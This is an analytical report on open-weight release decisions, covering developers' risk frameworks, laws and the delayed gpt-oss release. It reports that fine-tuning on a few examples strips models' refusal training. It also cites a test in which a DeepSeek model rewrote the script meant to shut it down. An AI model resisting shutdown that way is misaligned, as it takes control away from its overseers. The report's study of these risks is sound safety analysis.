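# Deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights when its dangers come to light after training

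## Open weights and risk found after training

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all published models this way. Occasionally a developer trains a model it meant to publish, then finds in testing that it may be close to giving real help with something like a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. (OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests.) By then the developer has already spent the money on training, but it still has to decide whether to publish the weights, offer the model in a more limited form, or keep it in-house.

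### Weights, fine-tuning and forms of release

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion parameters, is stored in a 60.8 GiB file, and runs on a single graphics chip with 80 GB of memory. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours. So nearly all the cost is in making the weights. Copying them costs almost nothing, and a small company can afford to run them.

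In pre-training, the most expensive stage of training, the model learns patterns from a huge body of text. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to reason step by step, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on additional data. The developer does this during post-training, and anyone else who has the weights can do it afterwards for far less than the original training cost. Many people have ordinary reasons to fine-tune a model, such as making it better at drafting contracts or at handling a language the developer neglected.

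*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of releasing a model by how much access they give, from none outside the company, through chat apps and programming interfaces (APIs), to weights, code and data that are free for any use. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, singles out the point where the weights become public, after which the developer can no longer update filters, cut off a user or shut the model down. Any option short of that point is *closed release*, however many people use the service. Once the weights are public, it is *open-weight release*, whatever the licence says. A licence can forbid weapons research, but it can't stop anyone from running the model for it. "Open source" is a narrower term, which usually implies published training code and data and a permissive licence as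 well.

Many developers of the most capable models also write down *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which their own rules require safeguards or forbid release. Zhang describes these rules as nested if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has passed a certain level in biology or cyberattack, the company must act, perhaps by limiting access to verified users or by not releasing the model to the public at all. A trained model that its developer is considering publishing is a *candidate*, and the decision becomes difficult when a candidate's results are close to a threshold.

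### What protects a service and what protects a download

The same model can be acceptable to offer as a service but not to release for download, because most of the protections are separate from the weights.

A company that runs a model on its own servers protects it with *service safeguards*. It filters inputs and outputs, monitors for patterns of abuse, and can ban accounts or ask customers to identify themselves. A developer who releases weights can publish a filter alongside them. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says this helps against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but anyone running the downloaded model can leave the filter out.

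At least one test gives a rough measurement of the gap. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model did so at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test covers one behaviour in one model, and it concerns loss of control, while most of the worry about downloadable weights concerns misuse. The result is also in slight tension with *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI. The framework leaves out loss of control on the ground that no substantial evidence shows open release making it worse.

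The published weights retain the model's training to refuse, but that training is easy to undo. Tse and colleagues review research showing that a small number of harmful training examples is enough, and that the model will write those examples when prompted. Some fine-tuning methods aim to make a model resist this tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute found that dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to defeat the current ones. Fine-tuning can also add harmful abilities that the model lacked at release. Only one capable team has to do the work, because it can post the altered model for everyone else to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable safeguards.

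A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, if similar problems had turned up there. That model was being downloaded over three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a more drastic case from June 2026. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two hosted models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off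 for all customers worldwide.

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove the file, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. Repairs are also harder, because a developer that hosts its model can fix it for every user at once, while people who downloaded the weights may not install the fix.

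Keeping weights closed does not reliably prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, and Tse and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can override refusals just as fine-tuning open weights can. But a developer that hosts its model can respond by fixing the vulnerability, banning the user or withdrawing the model, while one that has published the weights may never learn of the misuse.

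Tse and colleagues conclude that the limit should be lower for a model with published weights, since an ability that falls below the limit in a hosted model can exceed it in a published one. DeepSeek seems to have reached much the same view. Its policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. It is unclear whether the policy is in force. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day.

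### Why the danger may show only after training

A company may plan a release and pay for the training before it discovers that a model is dangerous, mainly because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its design and training data. Casper and colleagues found no practical theory for doing so. It is also hard to predict how well precautions taken before training will work. A developer can filter texts on dangerous biology out of the training data, but it may learn that the filter worked badly only at the end of a long run, and fixing the problem may require training again from scratch. OpenAI filtered the gpt-oss data for hazardous biological knowledge, but Casper and colleagues cite tests that found the filtering ineffective.

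Later stages of training also add abilities. Post-training taught the gpt-oss models to reason at length, browse the web and run code. Even after the weights are final, a model's test score depends on how the tester uses it. On the problems of a 2025 school mathematics competition, without tools, gpt-oss-120b got 50.4% right at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5% at its highest. A test of weapons knowledge at the low setting could similarly understate what the model can do. Testers also get better over time at *elicitation*, which means bringing out the most a model can do. A new prompt, tool or fine-tuning method can therefore raise a model's measured danger even when testers start from the same weights as before.

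Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic offers that model as a service, so it can keep monitoring how people use it. A developer with the same doubt about a model whose weights it may publish has to resolve it before release.

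### What "near a threshold" means

A candidate is near a threshold when the estimate of its danger falls below the limit, but the error range of the estimate, or the improvement that people will probably get out of the model after release, reaches the limit. Write $E$ for the estimate, $u$ for the possible error, $g$ for the later gain and $T$ for the limit. The candidate is near when

$$E < T \le E + u + g.$$

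Suppose a test has a limit of 60 and a model scores 50. If the developer offers the model as a service, adding 4 points for error and 3 for later gains brings the score to 57, which is below the limit. If the developer publishes the weights, the error might be 6 and the later gain 8. The total is then 64, which passes 60, so the model counts as near the limit. The error is larger because the developer has to guess what a wide range of attackers could do with the weights. Tse and colleagues make this point about *residual risk*, the risk left after counting only the safeguards that will hold in the planned form of release. For published weights, residual risk depends heavily on whether the model's refusals survive fine-tuning, which is hard to estimate. The later gain is larger because the published copy stays in circulation while tools and methods improve, and the developer can't add protection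 to it.

Real thresholds are often verbal descriptions, so nobody can do this sum exactly, but the idea is part of European practice. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that fall under the EU's AI Act, signatories keep a *safety margin* between the estimated risk and the limit. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that didn't bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people bypass. Signatories also have to act when a risk is acceptable today but will foreseeably become unacceptable soon.

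The limit can change over time because developers often consider *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose. OpenAI, for example, compared gpt-oss with other open models in biology. A model that looks dangerous by this measure may no longer look so six months later if someone else has published a stronger one.

### The order of the decision

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional". A developer can publish closed weights later, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) points out that an unreleased model can also become safer to publish over time, as defences around it improve and new evidence comes in. Holding back a harmless model temporarily deprives researchers who want to look inside it, defenders who want to run it on their own systems, and organisations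 that can't send their data to an outside server. If the model is dangerous, however, a developer that publishes it can't undo the mistake. When a few more weeks of testing would probably settle the doubt, waiting keeps both options open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists testing for worst-case misuse before release among its priorities largely for this reason.

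The asymmetry is weaker than it first sounds. Withheld weights have to stay secret, since a thief would get the model without the service's safeguards. (Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.) Other developers also keep publishing, and once an equally capable open model is out, withholding protects very little. Irreversibility is a good reason to examine a model more closely before publishing it, but whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the developer can learn in the meantime and what others release.

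In rough order, the decision goes like this:

1. Rule. The developer writes down its thresholds before it has a finished model that it is eager to ship. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the point of doing so under the EU code: companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, but they can't loosen it just before a release.
2. Halt. When early results come near a threshold, the developer stops the planned release and keeps the weights on its own machines.
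3. Test. Its staff play the attacker and try to make the candidate as dangerous as they can. This is *malicious fine-tuning*, also known as worst-case fine-tuning.
4. Judgement. People with the authority to say no compare the results with the threshold, the safety margin and what is already available elsewhere.
5. Choice. The developer publishes, holds the model back, offers it as a service, or opts for *staged release*, which widens access step by step with a fresh decision at each step. Under the EU code, a signatory that finds the risk unacceptable has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again, so the process can return to the third step several times.
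6. Follow-up. If the weights stay closed, the developer can reopen the question when defences or rival models change. If it has published them, it can still study what people build with the model and revise the rule for the next candidate.

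## What developers' rules require before weights are published

Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek have each written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. None of them forbids publishing weights as such. Each company defines levels of danger and attaches conditions to them, so the decision about a model often depends on a few words in a definition. Meta has also rewritten its rules, so readers can compare two wordings from the same company.

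### Meta's rules of February 2025

Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) would first name a catastrophic outcome to prevent, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected corporate network. Its staff would then write *threat scenarios*, which describe how someone might use a model to cause that outcome, and test how much a given model would help. The framework covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could achieve with existing tools and resources.

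The test results put a model at one of three levels:

- **Critical.** The model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned form of deployment. Meta stops development and limits access to a small number of experts.
- **High.** The model gives "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out. Meta does not release it, limits access to a core research team, and works on mitigations until the risk is moderate.
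- **Moderate.** The model gives no significant uplift. Meta can release it.

Meta's order not to release a model depended on "significant uplift", a much lower threshold than "uniquely enable", which governed the order to stop development. A model uniquely enables an attack only if the attacker could not manage without it. Suppose a model saves a trained chemist several months of work on a weapon that the chemist could have made anyway. The model doesn't uniquely enable anything, but it may well give significant uplift, and Meta would then have had to withhold it.

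Meta acknowledged in a footnote that the science of evaluation was too weak to give a definitive number for how much uplift is significant. Instead, experts would discuss the case and senior managers would approve the final assessment. Two careful reviewers could therefore read the same results and disagree about whether its rules allowed Meta to publish the weights.

If a model was rated Critical, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between the threat scenario and the actual catastrophe. If it found some, it would add new scenarios to the framework, repeat the assessment and assign the model the resulting level. This is sensible because a model that can do one essential part of an attack may still leave the attacker stuck at the next part. But it also meant that Meta could revise the test after a model had failed it, which writing the rules beforehand is supposed to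 prevent.

### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of the same document. The main differences are these:

| | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Test for Critical | Model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate this in the planned deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate this in the planned deployment |
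| Order at Critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Test for High | Significant uplift towards a scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Order at High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Access to a High model | Core research team | "Heightened access controls" |
| What "net new" is measured against | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |
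| Risk areas | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Approval | A leadership team | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |

The change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is a smaller retreat than the wording suggests, because the condition for release is nearly the same. The 2025 rules already allowed Meta to release a High model once mitigations had brought the risk down to moderate. Under version 2, Meta still can't deploy a High model until it has put mitigations in place, checked them, and reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The default did change, since a team with a High model used to start from a refusal and now starts from a list of things to do before launch.

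The same is largely true of development. In 2025 Meta promised to pause work on a Critical model while it investigated. The table in version 2 allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which is vague, but the text below the table is stricter and requires validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. The limits on access did become looser. They changed from "a small number of experts", which an auditor could check by counting people, to "heightened access controls", which is too vague to check that way.

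Several other changes make the rules stricter. "Substantially contribute" now appears in the test for Critical as well as the test for High, so Meta has to treat a model as Critical if merely continuing to develop it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The deployment half of the Critical test keeps the words "uniquely enable". Meta also counts as Critical a model that brings new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it can't estimate with current methods. In cyberattack, the 2025 scenario was a break-in at a fully patched network with the best available protection. The 2026 scenario needs only a target whose security is typical of its kind, which more models will be able to break into. (Meta did add a requirement that the attack cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.)

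The new baseline for "net new" may matter most for open weights. Under the 2025 wording, if another company had already published a model that let amateurs do something terrible, Meta could argue that its model added nothing new because existing tools already made the outcome possible. Version 2 excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, so a rival's release no longer gives Meta a reason to drop an outcome from its list.

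Both versions tie the Critical level to the planned form of deployment. Suppose a model would uniquely enable an attack, but filters and account bans would stop the attack if Meta hosted the model. The model would meet the deployment half of the Critical test only if Meta planned to offer it as a download, because the filters would stay on Meta's servers. Meta could therefore lower the model's level by changing the plan, though it doesn't spell this out. That is reasonable, since hosting the model does lower the risk, but a label such as "High" is uninformative unless it comes with the form of release that the assessors had in mind.

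Version 2 also covers testing and reporting in more detail. Meta normally assigns the level using a version of the model without its safety training or other mitigations, and tries to find the upper limit of what the model can do with the tools available in the planned deployment. It promises a preparedness report, with test results and the reasons for the decision, for each closed or open release of a frontier model. If it first offers a model as a service and later publishes the weights, it will update the report "promptly", which could still mean after the weights are published. In that case, outside experts couldn't use the updated report to catch a mistake before the release, and Meta can't take the weights back afterwards.

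Version 2 may already be out of date. In October 2026 Meta was citing a document with a different name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. That month Meta announced one model offered through an API (*Muse Wonder*, 2026) and another that could be downloaded (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Version 2 may not state the rules that Meta applied to either release.

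### DeepSeek's three tiers

Meta wrote one set of levels and adjusts for how a model is released. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026, which may not be in force, has separate approvals for releasing a model on its website and API and for publishing its weights.

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek assigns each candidate model a separate tier in four areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It does not use the model's overall benchmark ranking. As ChinaTechNews explains, a model that trails the leaders on average can still be among the most dangerous in one area. Loss of control includes self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报.

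DeepSeek sets the tier by comparing the candidate with two groups of existing models, the strongest that anyone can download and the strongest that companies offer only through controlled services:

- **L1.** The candidate is weaker than the strongest downloadable model. After the ordinary safety assessment, DeepSeek can publish the weights.
- **L2.** The candidate equals or beats the strongest downloadable model but falls short of the leading controlled ones. DeepSeek has to compare its risk with a *red line*, a level of danger that no release may reach. It also has to apply mitigations, test the model with the service safeguards switched off, consider a staged release, and get the approval of its ethics committee.
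- **L3.** The candidate equals or beats the leading controlled models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin between the residual risk and the red line, and the company has recorded that margin internally.

A high tier in one area is enough to trigger the stricter conditions. A model that is L3 in cyberattack needs a documented margin even if it is L1 in biology and manipulation.

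At L2, DeepSeek is supposed to prefer mitigations that still work after publication, as the Chinese technology site 智东西 reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). That favours removing dangerous knowledge during training over improving filters. The test without service safeguards applies to every model that DeepSeek plans to publish, in all four areas, and is a sensible minimum. It shows what a user could get by running the downloaded model unchanged, but not what they could get by training it further.

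The same gap affects another part of the assessment. For each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that form of release are good enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) gives DeepSeek's example of why tendency matters: a model that can deceive people but has no inclination to do so is a different case from one that has both the ability and the inclination. That distinction seems right for a hosted model but is less reassuring for a published one, because anyone with the weights can train the inclination into it.

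After the tests, DeepSeek estimates how likely and how severe each kind of harm would be, and records how uncertain each estimate is and why. It also records how much the release would add to existing risk, and the cumulative total of such additions. If the residual risk is unacceptable, the release does not go ahead. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists measures that include pausing the release, substituting a different version of the model and removing the dangerous ability. The policy thus allows a rejected model to be reworked and reconsidered.

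Since the tiers depend on what others have published, DeepSeek's obligations can shrink without any change to its own model. A candidate that is L2 in November becomes L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval if another company publishes a stronger model by December. But if DeepSeek's own last release is the strongest downloadable model in some area, every improvement on it in that area will be at least L2.

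The policy's red line is supposed to stay fixed. It refers to categories in a framework that Concordia AI published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full margin analyses for the most capable models. The model card (the document that accompanies a release) will confirm that DeepSeek did the assessment and will include the areas covered, a summary of the results and the reasons for publishing. An outsider could learn from it that a margin existed, but not how large it was.

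### OpenAI's High level and why a download can't meet it

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which applied to gpt-oss, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level in an area if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

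In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known threat, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the comparison is with a world that had no capable chatbots. That baseline doesn't change when other companies publish strong models, and in this respect it resembles Meta's second version much more than DeepSeek's tiers.

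OpenAI's rules allow it to deploy a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a hosted system that can operate a web browser, as High in biology. It launched the system in July 2025 with refusal training, conversation monitoring and account bans. If OpenAI had published the weights instead, only the refusal training would have remained, and users could easily have undone it.

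OpenAI's framework also calls for strong security around a High model, so that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the safeguards. Publishing the weights would defeat that purpose, because anyone could download them. With current methods, a High rating therefore rules out open-weight release in practice, although OpenAI has not written the rule as a ban. The rule would allow publication if someone invented safeguards that a determined attacker could not remove by fine-tuning the model.

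This is why OpenAI needed to know, before publishing gpt-oss, whether the model would still be below High after an attacker had modified it. Under the framework, testers try to estimate how capable a model could become in the hands of the attackers OpenAI has in mind. Attackers with only a chat window can try clever prompts, but those with the weights can also fine-tune the model, so the estimate has to allow for fine-tuning.

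Under one exception in the framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first establish that the risk really has changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to it. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI presents these conditions as protection against a race to the bottom, but they are hard to apply to open weights. Because users can strip the safeguards from any model they download, it is much less clear how one such model could be somewhat better protected than another than how one company's filters could be somewhat better than its rival's.

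### Who signs off

Each of these rules requires people to judge what counts as "significant uplift", "sufficient" mitigation or an adequate margin. It therefore matters who judges and whether they can oppose publication without serious consequences for themselves.

At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee, whose directors come from outside management, oversees the process and can overturn the decision. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured itself as a public benefit corporation, Delaware's attorney general set out conditions under which the committee can require mitigations, up to and including stopping a release. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie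 Mellon University.

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model's level. After mitigations, they decide whether to approve it, require more work or ask for more tests. One passage of version 2 lets either executive make that decision, while another makes deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval. The second passage would probably prevail in a dispute, because the Chief AI Officer supervises the director. Meta created the post of Chief AI Officer in 2025 for Alexandr Wang, whom it also put in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its most advanced models. If the second passage prevails, he has the final say on whether the models he is responsible for producing are safe to publish.

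Meta has some checks on this. An internal governance team periodically reviews risk management, the board oversees regulatory compliance, and a company-wide risk review must confirm before a launch that mitigations are in place. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. Their reports go to the internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so an employee who thinks one of those two officers approved a model wrongly would be reporting it partly to that officer. Still, naming two officers makes it clearer whom to hold responsible than referring to an unnamed "leadership team", as Meta did in 2025.

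DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The members come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when it thinks them necessary, which is weaker than giving them seats. It must approve the release of any L2 or L3 model's weights, so on paper it has more power than OpenAI's advisory group. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate a model to be organisationally independent of those that manage its release. This should protect the evidence from pressure, but the decision is more exposed because people from the product and model teams sit on the committee.

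Chinese reporters were sceptical when the policy appeared. 刘 wrote that it remains to be seen whether companies will strictly keep safety promises they wrote themselves, particularly when safety conflicts with commercial interests. 智东西 asked whether DeepSeek can keep up the testing without service safeguards, how it will quantify a safety margin, and whether it can react in time to warning signs after a release.

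Before the policy came out, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro model independently. Concordia published the results on 25 November 2026, including the unfavourable finding about the shutdown script. The policy also calls for model cards to summarise external evaluations. This is real but partial outside scrutiny, since Concordia also helped write the framework from which DeepSeek takes its red-line categories and had no power to stop the release. Outside experts may also take part in testing at Meta and OpenAI, but none of the three companies gives an external evaluator a veto.

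OpenAI's arrangement has the strongest formal check of the three, because people who don't run the company can overrule those who do. But they may not use that power. A board committee depends on management for most of what it knows about a model, and it would have to act against a launch that the chief executive had already approved.

### Legal duties at release

A company can change its own rules at any time, and until recently the only penalty for breaking them was embarrassment. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its heaviest duties, including this one, apply to developers with annual revenue above \$500 million. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has reached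 a dangerous level of capability and how it reviews its mitigations before deploying the model.

SB 53 treats open-weight release as deployment, because its definition of deployment covers making a model available to others for use, copying or modification. A large developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to \$1 million for each violation.

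The law requires a company to keep to the limit it has chosen for how dangerous a model it may publish, but does not set a limit itself. If the company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer whose model exceeded its limit could therefore weaken the rule, publish the weights, and justify the change to the public some weeks later, all within the letter of that provision.

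The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it requires developers to reduce the risk as well as describe it. The act has an exemption that is easy to misread as a general pass for open models. A developer that publishes weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the act otherwise demands. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption ends when a model has *systemic risk*, which the act presumes once training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observes that it stops exactly where frontier models start. (Constantin was writing about Muse Spark 1.3, whose weights Meta would not say whether it planned to publish.)

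The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even under a permissive licence such as the MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses for most of its weights. The European Commission (2025) offers the safety chapter of its Code of Practice as one way to comply. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the act and must show another way that it meets them.

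Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These orders work well for a hosted model but have little effect once the weights are public, so the Commission has to act before publication to prevent the harm.

Both laws use computing power to decide which models to cover, and a model can be near a dangerous level of ability while being well under those limits. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. The chips in question, Nvidia H100s, can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If they had run at that speed the whole time, the total would have been

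$$2.1\times10^{6}\ \text{hours}\times 3600\ \text{s/hour}\times 10^{15}\ \text{operations/s}\approx 7.6\times10^{24}\ \text{operations}.$$

Real training runs usually operate well below top speed, so the model probably fell below the European limit, and it was much further below the Californian one. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its abilities justify this. Unless it does, the decision about a model of that size depends almost entirely on the developer's own rules.

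China, where several of the main publishers of open weights are based, has not decided what it will require. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that China's rules on generative AI already commit the state to emphasizing development and security equally, and argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two for open models.

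## Stopping a release: the cases so far

Developers have seldom publicly stopped a planned open-weight release. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss in July 2025. Meta held back one size of Llama 2 in 2023, and the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) limited GLM-5.3 to chosen partners in August 2026. Developers offered several other models as services in 2026 before releasing the weights, but they had either scheduled the gap in advance or did not explain it.

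### The gpt-oss delay

OpenAI made the release of its open-weight reasoning model conditional on tests from the start. On 31 March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would publish the model's weights within months, making it OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). In his post, which appears in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025), Altman promised to test the model under the Preparedness Framework like any other, and to do extra work because people would modify it after release. Johannes Heidecke, a safety researcher at the company, added that OpenAI would not release models it believed to pose catastrophic risks, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI To Release Open-Weight AI Model*.

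The date then slipped twice:

- On 10 June, Altman moved the release from June to later in the summer. The research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. Altman never explained what it was, as BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* (2025) pointed out.
- On Friday 11 July, Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but needed time for "additional safety tests" and a review of "high-risk areas". He gave no new date.
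- On 5 August, OpenAI published the weights of both gpt-oss models.

The July delay therefore lasted about three weeks. The launch came 18 to 22 days later than it would have in the planned week, Monday 14 to Friday 18 July, and 25 days after Altman's notice.

OpenAI said little about why it delayed the release. Altman said that nobody can pull weights back once they are out, and that this was new for the company. Aidan Clark, who led the research, called the model phenomenal but wrote that the bar for an open release was high because "this one can't be deprecated", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Neither said which areas were high-risk, whether a test had gone badly, or what result would allow the launch.

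OpenAI has not tied the halt to any test result. Altman's phrase "high-risk areas" may mean that a biology test had returned an alarming score, but it fits equally well with a test that nobody had run yet, or with a reviewer who thought the existing tests were too weak. In the results OpenAI published in August, its deliberately worsened version of the model stayed below the High level, and OpenAI said this contributed to its decision to release. Those results don't show what its staff were worried about on 11 July.

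The June delay may also have helped cause the July one. If the research team's discovery led to changes in the model's weights, any danger tests from before June were run on a model that OpenAI no longer meant to ship, and someone would have had to repeat them. This is a guess, since OpenAI has never connected the two delays.

### Did competitors cause it?

On the day of Altman's notice, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with nearly a trillion parameters and impressive coding ability. Some people online concluded that OpenAI feared being outshone, though Gizmodo (2025) found no confirmation of this. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, presented the delay as a sign that OpenAI found it hard to keep pace with Chinese open models. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, called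 the release a strategic response to open-source competition and reported that OpenAI declined at launch to compare its models with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's.

The coincidence of dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a notable open model comes out every two weeks on average. The chance that at least one comes out on the day of a given announcement, or on the day before or after, is

$$1-e^{-3/14}\approx 0.19.$$

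The competition theory doesn't guarantee such a coincidence, because a company worried about a rival could just as well have launched early. Even if the theory did guarantee it, seeing the coincidence would multiply the odds in the theory's favour by only about five, so odds of 1 to 20 would become roughly 1 to 4.

Goldman gives good evidence that OpenAI had a commercial motive, but mainly for publishing an open model at all, and much less for waiting to do so. Waiting helps against a rival only if the developer uses the time to improve its model, and it also gives other rivals time to publish something better.

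Gizmodo also quoted a different rumour from Yuchen Jin, who posts about AI on X. Jin dismissed the Kimi story and wrote on 13 July that OpenAI had "realized a big issue just before release", but could not share the reason. Gizmodo raised the possibility that OpenAI might have to retrain the model. The timing doesn't rule this out, since about 3,500 chips running without a break for 25 days (600 hours) could have repeated the larger model's 2.1 million chip-hours of training. That would have left no time for post-training or tests, so a smaller repair seems much more likely, if there was a repair at all. Jin's claim is also compatible with Altman's, because the issue could have been a safety problem.

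OpenAI's stated reason, that it needed more time for testing, has the most support. It had promised extra testing in March, said in July that it needed more, and published an unusual amount of it in August. Some of that work was probably under way before the halt, so it doesn't prove that testing took up the whole three weeks. Competition may well have affected how long OpenAI was willing to wait.

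### Llama 2 34B

Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It had also trained a 34-billion-parameter version. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that model's scores alongside the others but states in a footnote that Meta was delaying its release "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team". *Red-teaming* means having people attack a model, in this case by trying to provoke harmful answers.

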